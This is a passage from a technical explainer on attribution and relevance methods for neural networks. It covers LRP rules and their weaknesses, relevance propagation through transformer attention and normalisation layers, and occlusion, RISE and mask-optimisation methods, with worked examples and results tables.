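The map (1, 1, 0.5) credits x₁ and x₂, which the plain gradient misses, only because it leaves out the unit that makes them saturate. It is the gradient of h₁ + 0.5·h₃ rather than of f. Its entries add up to 2.5, and Montavon and colleagues point out that these methods don't conserve relevance, so their maps can't be read directly as relevance scores.

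Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines from photographs, and these can look like an explanation. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) cites a 2018 theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues indicating that the method tends to reconstruct the input image instead of explaining the decision. If so, the outlines show the photograph's edges, whether or not the network used them for the class in question.

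### Why positive-only rules lose sight of later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a related problem with rules that pass back only positive shares. Suppose each layer has two units, and every unit passes 2/3 of its relevance to the unit directly below and 1/3 to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the left unit, the split is (0.67, 0.33) after one layer, (0.56, 0.44) after two and (0.502, 0.498) after five. Starting on the right unit gives the mirror image, so after five layers the split is almost the same wherever the relevance started.

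Each layer's shares form a matrix of non-negative numbers, and a backward pass multiplies these matrices together. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layers can then change only the overall scale of the map, and normalizing the map for display removes that change. Negative shares can prevent this convergence. For example, if each unit passed 4/3 of its relevance straight down and −1/3 to the other unit, the difference between left and right would grow at every layer instead of shrinking.

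To measure the effect, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors and propagated these down through VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, using 200 images. They compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Apart from the basic rule and DeepLIFT, nearly every method reached at least 0.99, including the common setting α = 2, β = 1, even though it allows negative shares. With α = 5 and β = 4, the effect was weaker on VGG-16, but the maps were noisy.

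The maps also barely depended on the class. On one photograph, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. DeepLIFT avoided the problem because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. Removing that mixing made DeepLIFT's vectors converge too.

Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why this went unnoticed. Standard test images usually contain one main object, so a map that ignores the class can still mark the right region. It is also easy to blame the network for a strange map. The loss may do little harm in some tasks, for example when local details in a brain scan are enough to predict a disease. LRP has also helped to expose classifiers that relied on accidental cues, such as a watermark on pictures of horses (covered later).

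*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading these maps as showing the input information a network used, rather than as scores for the inputs. This reading could explain why the maps help to find accidental cues, but accepting it means giving up the idea that each number measures a contribution. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that relevance can take different paths through a trained network and a randomised one even when the two networks' maps look alike. The backward pass therefore retains some information about the later layers, but the finished map may not show it.

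### Different rules for different layers

The usual remedy is to apply the positive-only rule to the convolutional layers and the basic or ε rule to the last, fully connected layers, where signs matter most for telling classes apart. On the small network, applying the basic rule at the output and then the positive-only rule gives (1/3, 2/3, 1/2). The first step preserves the negative relevance of h₂, and the second passes it on without losing any to the bias. The exact match with DeepLIFT is specific to this network, whose first-layer weights are all positive or zero.

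In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) used such a combination on networks that detect skin, breast and lung tumours in microscope images. They applied the ε rule with ε = 1 to the final layer and the positive-only rule to the convolutional layers. A pathologist labelled 8,486 individual cells in the test images. For all three cancers, the relevance scores separated cancer cells from other cells clearly better than chance. This is good evidence that the maps can locate what a pathologist would look for, but the comparison did not test whether the maps reflect the network's later layers.

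Sixt and colleagues tested the combination on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On VGG-16, randomising the weights did change the maps, but mostly by making whole patches brighter or darker. The fully connected layers can set how much relevance each cell of the last convolutional grid gets, but the positive-only rule then fills in the same fine detail whatever that amount is. The sharp detail therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence about the class, and the part that responds to the class may be about as coarse as a Grad-CAM map. On ResNet-50, the combination did not fix the problem. That network ends in a 7 × 7 grid and average pooling, and even a few 3 × 3 filters mix relevance across most of a grid that small.

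Combining rules is a partial fix, and it works better for some architectures than others. Montavon and colleagues recommend building networks with as few fully connected layers as accuracy allows, so that relevance stays tied to the predicted class.

### What propagation requires

LRP needs the weights and the output of every unit, so it can't explain a classifier that is available only through its predictions. It doesn't need derivatives, and Bach and colleagues also applied it to older image classifiers built from counts of local patterns, some with discontinuous steps. Each type of layer needs a rule. For pooling, Montavon and colleagues divide relevance in proportion to the pooled values. Normalisation layers, gates that multiply signals and attention layers need separate rules, and the deep Taylor argument doesn't clearly extend to them. Sarpong and Commey list a modified backward rule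 among the hidden choices behind misleading maps, so a paper should state the rule used in each layer, along with any values of α, β, γ or ε.

LRP can also violate implementation invariance. For example, the function f = 0.5·ReLU(x₃) ignores x₁ and x₂. Adding two units that both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with output weights of 1 and −1, doesn't change the function, because the units cancel for every input. At (1, 2, 1), both versions output 0.5, and the basic rule gives relevances of (0, 0, 0.5) for both. The positive-only rule gives (0, 0, 0.5) for the first version but (0.14, 0.29, 0.07) for the second, so 86% of the relevance goes to x₁ and x₂, which have no effect on the score.

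## Relevance propagation in transformers

The propagation rules described so far suit units that add up weighted inputs. Transformers, the networks behind large language models and many recent image classifiers, also contain attention layers, which multiply signals by one another, and normalisation layers, which divide signals by their spread. The older rules do not propagate relevance correctly through either type of layer.

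### Attention and layer normalisation

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or word pieces in a text and square patches in a photograph. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In an attention layer, every token collects information from the others. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three tables of learned weights to get a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one token, it compares that token's query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values with these weights:

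zᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d
pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σₖ e^zₖ
y = Σᵢ pᵢ·vᵢ

Here d is the length of the key, the zᵢ are the attention logits and the pᵢ are the attention weights. A layer runs several such "heads" in parallel and adds the result to the token's original vector through a residual connection.

Suppose two tokens have attention weights 0.8 and 0.2 and values 1 and 3. The output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If this output is also the class score, the relevance to divide is 1.4.

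Layer normalisation takes the numbers that represent one token, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + δ)

The tiny constant δ prevents division by zero. Without it, the pair (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1), and so does (10, 30).

### Attention weights as relevance scores

Attention weights are an incomplete relevance map because they leave out the values, although they provide one non-negative number per token with no extra computation. In the example, the second token has a quarter of the first token's weight but contributes 0.6 to the output, compared with 0.8 for the first. If both values were 1.4, the output would be 1.4 whatever the weights were.

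Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that across a range of language tasks, attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based importance, and very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They also found that the alternative weights did badly in a diagnostic test, so the existence of such weights doesn't prove that the learned ones are useless. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that someone who wants to know which tokens mattered most can use methods designed for that purpose, and has no particular reason to prefer attention.

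Attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced, combines the weights of all the layers. For each layer, it averages the heads into one matrix A, whose rows show how much each token attends to the others. It then mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

Â = 0.5·A + 0.5·I
Rollout = Â(last layer) × … × Â(first layer)

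Suppose the first token's attention weights are (0.8, 0.2) and the second's are (0.4, 0.6). After mixing, the rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). Over two such layers, the first token's relevance to itself is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, and the second token's relevance to it is the remaining 0.17. Attention flow, a slower alternative from the same paper, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between tokens.

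Rollout gives the same map for every class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. It also ignores the values and the feed-forward layers between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, which need not match how the network's internal vectors change. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns that did not depend on the data. Much of the predictive power may therefore lie in the parts that rollout leaves out.

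### Where relevance gets lost

In ReLU networks, gradient × input is equivalent to the basic propagation rule. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens when gradient × input passes through the two new layers.

Layer normalisation is the worse case. Multiplying all its inputs by 10 leaves its outputs practically unchanged, so the products of slope and input must nearly cancel. The exact relation is

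total relevance below = δ / (variance + δ) × total relevance above

With a variance of 1 and δ = 0.01, only about 1% of the relevance gets through.

In attention, a token affects the output through both its value and its weight. Suppose two tokens have values 1 and 3, and each token's logit is −0.69 times its value. The attention weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the output is 1.4. Raising the first value slightly increases the output directly by 0.8 per unit. It also shifts weight to the second token, whose value is larger, so the full slope is 1.02. The second token's slope is −0.02. Gradient × input therefore assigns the tokens about 1.02 and −0.07, which sum to only 68% of the output.

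The missing 0.44 is the size of the attention-weighted covariance between the logits and the values. Ali and colleagues prove that, for centred inputs, the total changes by twice this kind of covariance when the query also counts as an input. Some heads therefore get too much relevance and others too little.

### Conservative propagation

Their repair is to treat the attention weights as constants while computing the map. The layer then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, and the basic rule divides its relevance in proportion to the terms:

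R(vᵢ) = pᵢ·vᵢ / (Σₖ pₖ·vₖ) · R(y)

In the example, the tokens get 0.8 and 0.6. For layer normalisation, the method freezes the divisor in the same way. Programmers only need to block the gradient at these two places and then run gradient × input, which takes no longer than before.

Ali and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, tweets, handwritten digits and molecules, and reported better results than existing methods on most tasks. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied propagation rules only in the attention blocks, not in the feed-forward blocks, so results reported under the same method name may come from different procedures.

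### AttnLRP

Freezing the attention weights gives no relevance to the queries and keys that determined them. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) propagates relevance through both the attention weights and the values, splitting the relevance of each product pᵢ·vᵢ equally between its two factors. In the example, the values get 0.4 and 0.3, and so do the attention weights, for a total of 0.7 each.

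The weights' share then has to pass through the softmax. The rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion:

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ · Σₖ R(pₖ))

A final step divides each logit's relevance equally between the query and the key. With the logits from before, −0.69 and −2.08, the softmax rule gives

R(z₁) = −0.69 × (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.11
R(z₂) = −2.08 × (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.7) = −0.33

These scores add up to −0.22, although the incoming relevance was 0.7. The way the relevance is divided also depends on an arbitrary choice, because adding 2.08 to both logits changes the scores to −0.22 and 0 but leaves the attention weights the same.

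Achtibat and colleagues nevertheless report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on several language models and vision transformers, and that it took about as much computation as a single backward pass.

### Comparing the two with leaving out one token

You and colleagues compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the class logit falls when one token is missing. They used BERT, a language model, on two collections of film reviews, SST and the longer IMDB reviews. The removal scores in the table measure how much higher the logit stays when the least relevant tokens are removed first than when the most relevant are. Higher scores are better in every column.

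| Method | Leave-one-out correlation, SST | Leave-one-out correlation, IMDB | Removal, SST | Removal, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Conservative propagation clearly outperforms AttnLRP only in the SST correlations. On IMDB the two methods are nearly equal, and both agree poorly with leave-one-out. AttnLRP does slightly better in the removal test on SST.

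Freezing the attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. attribute this to the softmax rule. When the logits are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly uniform, and a first-order expansion misses the large effect of removing a token. But switching from AttnLRP to conservative propagation also removes the half-and-half split of relevance, so the comparison cannot separate the two possible causes.

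When relevance is split equally between the two factors of a product, the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For example, the function x₁·x₂·x₃ has an output of 24 at (2, 3, 4). If a network computes it as (x₁·x₂)·x₃, the split gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁·x₂, which is then divided into 6 and 6, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network computes x₁·(x₂·x₃) instead, the scores are (12, 6, 6). The leave-one-out score is 24 for every input in both cases, because setting any input to zero makes the output zero.

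The same happened in small networks trained on handwritten digits. Their attention had no softmax, so the matrix products could be computed in either order. The two orders gave identical outputs, but their AttnLRP maps correlated with each other at only 0.79, and neither map's correlation with leave-one-out exceeded 0.07. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both orders, as its axioms guarantee, but these correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37. In ordinary attention, the softmax comes between the two products and fixes their order, so the experiment shows that the rule is flawed but not how much harm the flaw does in BERT.

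### Relevance for position

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add a positional encoding, a set of numbers that represents each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier methods lose the relevance that belongs to these encodings, and tracks it separately.

In the simplest design, the network adds a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Relevance propagation splits the relevance of each entry in the sum between the two vectors, in proportion to how much each contributed. If an entry of 3 is the sum of 2 from the token and 1 from its position, and its relevance is 0.6, the token gets 0.4 and the position gets 0.2.

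Other designs encode position at every attention layer. Rotary encoding, which LLaMA models use, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation gets half the relevance of each rotated query and key. ALiBi adds a distance term to the attention logit of each pair of tokens, and this term gets a proportional share of the logit's relevance. The method collects positional relevance at each layer, then sums only the positive entries for each token, so the final map no longer has to sum to the class score.

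Bakish and colleagues construct a small transformer whose output depends only on position, and the existing propagation rules give every token in it a score of zero. In DeiT, a family of vision transformers, the positional part made up about 17% of all relevance in the tiny version, 22% in the small version and 9% in the base version.

The practical gains were moderate. On LLaMA 2-7B, in a test that adds words in order of relevance, the error fell from 7.6 with AttnLRP to 6.5, and positional relevance alone reached 6.8. On TinyLLaMA, a much smaller model, the error fell from 8.1 to 4.9 when words were added but rose slightly, from 4.03 to 4.08, when they were removed. On DeiT, removing the least relevant patches first did less damage than with AttnLRP, but results were worse than AttnLRP's in half of the comparisons that removed the most relevant patches first.

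### Checking conservation in newer vision transformers

Many vision transformers merge neighbouring patches as they go, or attend only within small windows, and AttnLRP has no rules for these steps. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, reduce them to four types of operation:

- **Linear maps**, including the merging of patches, divide relevance in proportion to contributions, with extra weight for positive ones (the γ rule).
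- **Products of two signals**, as in attention, freeze one factor.
- **Normalisations and gates** freeze the divisor or the gate.
- **Rearrangements**, such as cutting an image into windows, pass relevance along unchanged.

If each step conserves relevance, so does any sequence of them. A new design made of these four operations therefore needs no new rule.

To check this, Nishankar and colleagues divided the total relevance by the class logit, so a ratio of 1 means perfect conservation. They compared HiLRP with AttnLRP, using ordinary gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. The hit rate is again the share of maps whose highest point lies on the object.

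| Network | AttnLRP total | HiLRP total | AttnLRP hit rate | HiLRP hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP's relevance values sum to zero on four networks and to a total three times too large on the fifth, yet most of its maps still mark the object. A good hit rate therefore doesn't show that a map's values split the network's score across the image. The objects in these photographs are also large and central, which makes them easier to hit. On two other localisation measures, a blurry spot placed in the middle of every picture, regardless of its content, scored better than every method.

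HiLRP's relevance totals are well below 1. Relevance is conserved to within rounding error only between tokens, in a high-precision reference implementation, and the rule used where pixels become tokens breaks this conservation. In a separate comparison, freezing the attention weights kept 0.82 of the relevance, while the softmax rule kept 0.29. On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the softmax rule located objects better but more than doubled the conservation error, so a map that locates objects better can account for the logit less accurately.

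### Relevance as routes through the network

A relevance map shows how much relevance reaches each input, but not which paths it took through the network. The two-player game in *Playing the Network Backward*, mentioned earlier for the αβ rules, records these paths.

One version, the Stopping Game, reproduces the gradient. Play stops at any unit that was off in the forward pass. Otherwise, it moves to an input with probability proportional to the absolute value of the connecting weight. Negative weights pass the turn as before. The game multiplies each route by the sum of the absolute weights at every unit along it, because these weights need not add up to 1 as probabilities do.

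In the small network at (1, 2, 1), the output's weights have sizes 1, 1 and 0.5, which total 2.5, so play moves to h₁ with probability 0.4. From there it moves to x₁ with probability 0.5. This route has probability 0.2 and a multiplier of 2.5 × 2 = 5, so its weight is 1. The route to x₁ through h₂ also has a weight of 1 but arrives on the opponent's turn, so it is subtracted, and the gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 − 1 = 0. The distribution of routes still contains these two cancelling routes, which the map (0, 0, 0.5) does not show.

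The Routing Game reproduces the αβ rules. Its players choose inputs according to how much each contributed, and get a bonus for spreading their choices. A temperature τ sets the size of the bonus, and an input with contribution c gets a probability proportional to c^(1/τ). At h₁, x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 2, so their probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3 with τ = 1, as under the positive-only rule, and 1/5 and 4/5 with τ = 0.5. A lower temperature therefore concentrates relevance on the strongest routes. The parameters α and β weight the routes through positive and negative connections, and ε corresponds to an option to stop early.

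At attention layers, the framework treats the attention weights as fixed probabilities and propagates relevance only through the values, as conservative propagation does. The proofs for ReLU networks therefore apply to transformers only when the attention weights and normalisation are held fixed.

#### Comparing routes instead of maps

Two networks with route distributions P and Q can be compared by their Hellinger distance:

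H = √(1 − Σ √(P(route) · Q(route)))

The distance H is 0 if the two distributions over routes are identical and 1 if they share no routes. Suppose two networks both give all relevance to x₁, one through its first hidden unit and the other through its second. Their relevance maps are the same, but H = 1 because they share no routes. A single backward pass computes H without listing the routes.

*Playing the Network Backward* uses this distance in the weight-randomisation test, which replaces trained weights with random ones layer by layer, from the output down. The distance rose sharply at the first randomised layer and then stayed close to its value for fully random networks. The maps changed less. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the αβ map of the fully randomised network still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of all the methods tested. Across images, the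 distance between routes was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps, with absolute correlations of at most 0.19.

The distance needs careful reading, because merely renumbering a network's hidden units can make it large without changing the function.

#### Localisation on a vision transformer

The framework also leads to new ways of making maps. On ViT-B/16, the best version for locating objects used a temperature of 0.4 and "risk-averse" players, which avoided tokens whose attention logits were sensitive to noise. The evaluation used 565 photographs with exact object outlines. "On object" is the share of relevance inside the outline. "Removal" is the area under the score curve during the first 20% of removals, and "instability" is the largest change in the map under small changes to the input. Lower values are better for removal and instability.

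| Method | On object | Removal | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| γ rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Routing Game, exact αβ rule | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Routing Game, tuned | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The tuned game puts the most relevance on the object, and it also led on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, without retuning (0.459, compared with 0.413 for the best alternative). But it does worse than AttnLRP at finding the pixels that the score depends on. A version tuned for removal improved to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. The original tuned game's maps are also over four times as unstable as those of the exact αβ rule. Concentrating relevance on the object can hide any use the network makes of the background.

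### What freezing the attention weights assumes

Conservative propagation, HiLRP and the Routing Game all treat the attention pattern as fixed. They assign relevance based on how the values produced the output under that pattern, not on how the pattern was formed. A word therefore gets no relevance for directing attention to another word, even if that is its only effect on the output.

The two-token example shows how much this can matter. You and colleagues removed words by excluding them from attention. Removing the first token this way leaves all the attention on the second and raises the output from 1.4 to 3, so the first token's leave-one-out score is −1.6. Removing the second lowers the output to 1, for a score of 0.4. With frozen weights, the scores are 0.8 and 0.6. The first token contributes 0.8 but also draws attention away from a larger value, and only the leave-one-out score includes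 that effect. The frozen scores would be correct if removing a token set its value to zero and left both attention weights unchanged.

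## Occlusion and learned masks

Occlusion covers part of the input, runs the classifier again and takes the fall in the class score as the relevance of the covered part. It needs only that score, whereas most of the methods so far use the network's gradients or the outputs of its internal units.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to test whether an image network recognises an object or relies on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most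 sensitive to a wheel. The region that most activates a feature map is therefore not always the region that most affects the classification.

For a patch P, the relevance is

O(P) = f(x) − f(x with P covered)

and it is negative if covering the patch raises the score. The leave-one-out scores used earlier for words are the same calculation with one token as the patch.

We can apply occlusion to the small network at (1, 2, 1) by covering one input at a time with 0. Covering x₁ or x₂ alone leaves f at 1.5, and covering x₃ lowers it by 0.5, so the map is (0, 0, 0.5). But covering x₁ and x₂ together lowers f by 1, which shows that covering one feature at a time misses features that can substitute for each other.

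Gradient × input gives the same map here, but occlusion handles partial saturation better. At (0.9, 0.3, 1), the first term is just over its ceiling, so gradient × input still gives (0, 0, 0.5). Occlusion gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.5), because neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is enough to reach the ceiling.

A larger patch can detect features that substitute for each other if they are adjacent. In the small network, a patch two inputs wide has two positions. Covering x₁ and x₂ lowers the output by 1, and covering x₂ and x₃ lowers it by 0.5. Averaging over the patches that cover each input gives (1, 0.75, 0.5). But a dog's two ears may be too far apart for one patch, and a patch big enough for both would blur the map. Trying every combination of patches is infeasible, because a photograph divided into 14 × 14 patches has 19,110 pairs of patches and 2¹⁹⁶ subsets. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based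 methods for explaining deep neural networks*, call this combinatorial explosion the main challenge for attribution methods.

### Random masks

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, tries a random sample of the combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the relevance of a feature as the average score over random masks that keep it:

Sᵢ = average of f(x·M) over masks M with Mᵢ = 1

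The small network has eight possible masks. If each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, all eight are equally likely.

| Kept | none | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₃ | x₂, x₃ | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The four masks that keep x₁ have scores of 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which average 1.25. The scores of the masks that keep x₂ also average 1.25. The four that keep x₃ have scores of 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which again average 1.25. The map is (1.25, 1.25, 1.25).

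These numbers add up to 3.75, although f is only 1.5. Each entry is an average of whole scores, to which the other kept features also contribute, so the same credit appears several times. A fourth input that the network ignored would get 1.0, the average over all eight masks. A RISE map therefore can't be read as a division of the score, and a high number doesn't by itself mean that a feature matters. Subtracting the average score over the masks that remove a feature leaves 0.5 for each input. These differences happen to add up to 1.5, but they don't in general. (LIME and SHAP, the subject of the next section, share credit over subsets in a more principled way.)

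Even the ranking depends on how often the masks keep a feature. If the masks keep each feature with 90% probability, x₁ and x₂ each get 1.45 and x₃ gets 1.49. At 10%, x₁ and x₂ each get 1.05 and x₃ gets only 0.69. The ranking changes because x₁ and x₂ can replace each other, so each adds little when the masks usually keep the other and more when they usually remove it.

For photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask as a grid of 7 × 7 zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the picture and shift it by a random number of pixels. Masking single pixels independently could trigger adversarial effects, in which slight changes to an image swing the score. It would also leave 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible masks to sample from, compared with 2⁴⁹ for the coarse grid. After enlargement a pixel can be partly kept, so the program weights each score by the mask's value at that pixel:

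Sᵢ ≈ Σₖ f(x·Mₖ)·Mₖᵢ / (N·p)

Here N is the number of masks and p is the chance of keeping a cell. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the formula gives the average score with the pixel included, but only if one ignores the in-between values.

RISE can be informative despite its odd scale. Petsiuk and colleagues used it on a photograph of sheep in which ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. On Pascal VOC, the highest point of the map for VGG-16 fell on the object in 87% of cases, compared with 80% for the best of four methods that use the network's internals. With ResNet-50 on COCO, another photograph collection, CAM scored 58% and RISE 56%. Some maps stay noisy, especially when objects vary in size, because RISE uses only a sample of the possible masks.

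### Masks found by optimisation

Instead of sampling masks, a program can search for one with a large effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest deletion that destroys the class score. Each pixel u has a mask value mᵤ between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept), and the search minimises

λ₁·Σᵤ (1 − mᵤ) + λ₂·Σᵤ |∇mᵤ|^β + f(x masked by m)

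The first term penalises every deleted pixel, the second penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, and the third is the score after deletion. The paper uses the class probability for f. It also describes a preservation game, where the goal is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high.

The two games can give very different masks. For the small network with 0 as the replacement, λ₁ = 0.3 and no smoothness penalty, the best deletion mask is (0, 0, 0), which removes everything. Removing x₁ and x₂ adds 0.6 to the penalty but lowers f by 1, and removing x₃ adds 0.3 but lowers f by 0.5. The best preservation mask is (0, 0.5, 1). It removes x₁ and halves x₂ to 1, which is just enough to bring the first term to its maximum. The 0.5 is therefore the fraction of x₂ that suffices, not its contribution. If λ₁ rises to 0.8, the deletion game removes nothing and the preservation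 game also removes x₃.

Because the search follows gradients, it can also stop before reaching the lowest total. When the deletion game starts from the full mask (1, 1, 1), the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are zero, so the search removes only x₃ and stops at a total of 1.3. Removing everything would lower the total to 0.9. Fong and Vedaldi instead start from a circular mask in the middle of the picture, just large enough to suppress 99% of the score.

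#### Why the mask has to be smooth

A neural network can respond strangely to patterns that almost never occur in photographs. Without a penalty on the mask's shape, a search over its thousands of values tends to find such patterns. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask formed swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole visible and added sharp artifacts to the sky. Both pictures fooled the network, but neither mask showed what the network normally relies on.

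The smoothness penalty discourages such patterns. Along a row of four pixels, the mask 1, 1, 0, 0 has one jump and the mask 1, 0, 1, 0 has three, so the second gets three times the penalty. Fong and Vedaldi use β = 3, which also favours gradual edges, since one jump of 1 adds 1 to the penalty and two steps of 0.5 add only 2 × 0.125 = 0.25. They also learn the mask on a 28 × 28 grid and shift it randomly by a few pixels during the search, so that it can't depend on exact positions. The drawback is that the maps missed very small objects.

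Because a mask is an edit to the picture, researchers can check its result with further edits. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon, not the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon by hand lowered the "chocolate sauce" score more than blurring the jar. Fong and Vedaldi looked through some training pictures of chocolate sauce and found that spoons seemed more common than jars.

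#### Fixing the area instead

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ have no natural values, because score, area and roughness have no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the area of the mask and search only for the highest score. To enforce an area of 10%, for example, they sort the mask values and compare them with a list that is 90% zeros and 10% ones. They build the mask by spreading each marked point into a small soft-edged disk, which makes it smooth.

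They repeat the search for six areas, from 5% to 80% of the photograph, and keep the smallest that reaches a chosen score, by default the score of the whole photograph. In one example, about 15% of the photograph scored higher than the whole.

In the small network, the best single feature gives f = 1, and two features can reach 1.5. The smallest sufficient mask keeps x₃ and either x₁ or x₂. Fong and colleagues point out that such a mask is informative about a whole family of others, because no smaller one reaches the same score. But an equally small one may, and the map shows only one of them. (Rate-Distortion Explanation, covered later, also looks for a small sufficient set.)

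### What to put in place of the covered part

A classifier with a fixed number of inputs can't process a photograph with missing pixels, so removed pixels need replacement values. The choice of those values changes what the test measures.

The simplest way to hide a region is to fill it with a fixed colour. The fall in the score then measures the effect of turning the region that colour, which may be very different from the effect of removing an object. A black patch can make a black cat seem irrelevant, as a black baseline does in Integrated Gradients, and on a white cat it adds a black square with sharp edges. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon.

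Filling the patch with the mean of the training data makes its colour less arbitrary, but the patch has the same edges. With a mean of (1, 1, 1), the small network's map at (1, 2, 1) becomes (0, 0, 0), as with Integrated Gradients.

Other versions of occlusion fill the patch with texture instead of a uniform colour. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes one that uses random pixel values. But such noise is no more common in photographs than grey squares are.

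Blurring a patch, like using a blurred baseline, measures how much the detail mattered. It creates fewer sharp edges than constant colours or noise, which Fong and Vedaldi found led to artifacts more easily. But blurring may remove too little. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail of a small blurred region from its surroundings and remaining colour. A small patch can then score near zero even though the network used it.

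A generated replacement is a plausible guess based on the rest of the input, so the resulting score measures what the region adds to the information already in the rest. Suppose that x₃ always equals x₁ in the data. Given x₁ = 1, a good generator puts x₃ = 1 back, and x₃ scores 0, although the network adds 0.5·x₃ to its output. The score correctly indicates that x₃ carries no information beyond x₁, but it is misleading about what the network computes. Setting x₃ to 0 shows the 0.5 but creates an input, (1, 2, 0), that never occurs in the data.

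Generated replacements also depend on the quality of the generator. It may leave a visible seam, or it may replace a dog's face with another dog's face, in which case the score hardly falls. Generating replacements can also be slow. Abhishek and Kamath report that a method by Zintgraf and colleagues, which samples replacements conditioned on the rest of the image, took 70 minutes on average to explain one VGG-16 prediction, even on a graphics processor.

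Each of these fillings can produce an input unlike the training images, so a fall in the score may partly reflect how unnatural the picture looks. Fong and Vedaldi used blur to learn masks for 5,000 photographs, simplified the masks, and then applied them with blur, noise and a constant colour. The scores dropped quickly in all three cases, which suggests that smooth masks found with one filling often mark regions that matter under others too. The result doesn't rule out an effect common to all three fillings, since each makes the picture less natural.

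### Learning to rank regions

Searching for a new mask for every photograph is slow. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues avoid this search in *Learn to Rank* (2026) by training a second network, the explainer, to produce the map directly. They call the method Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA).

During training, the program averages the explainer's map over each cell of a grid and ranks the cells by these averages. The deletion test removes cells from the photograph in that order, and the insertion test adds them to a blank image in the same order. The explainer learns to produce maps that make the class probability fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

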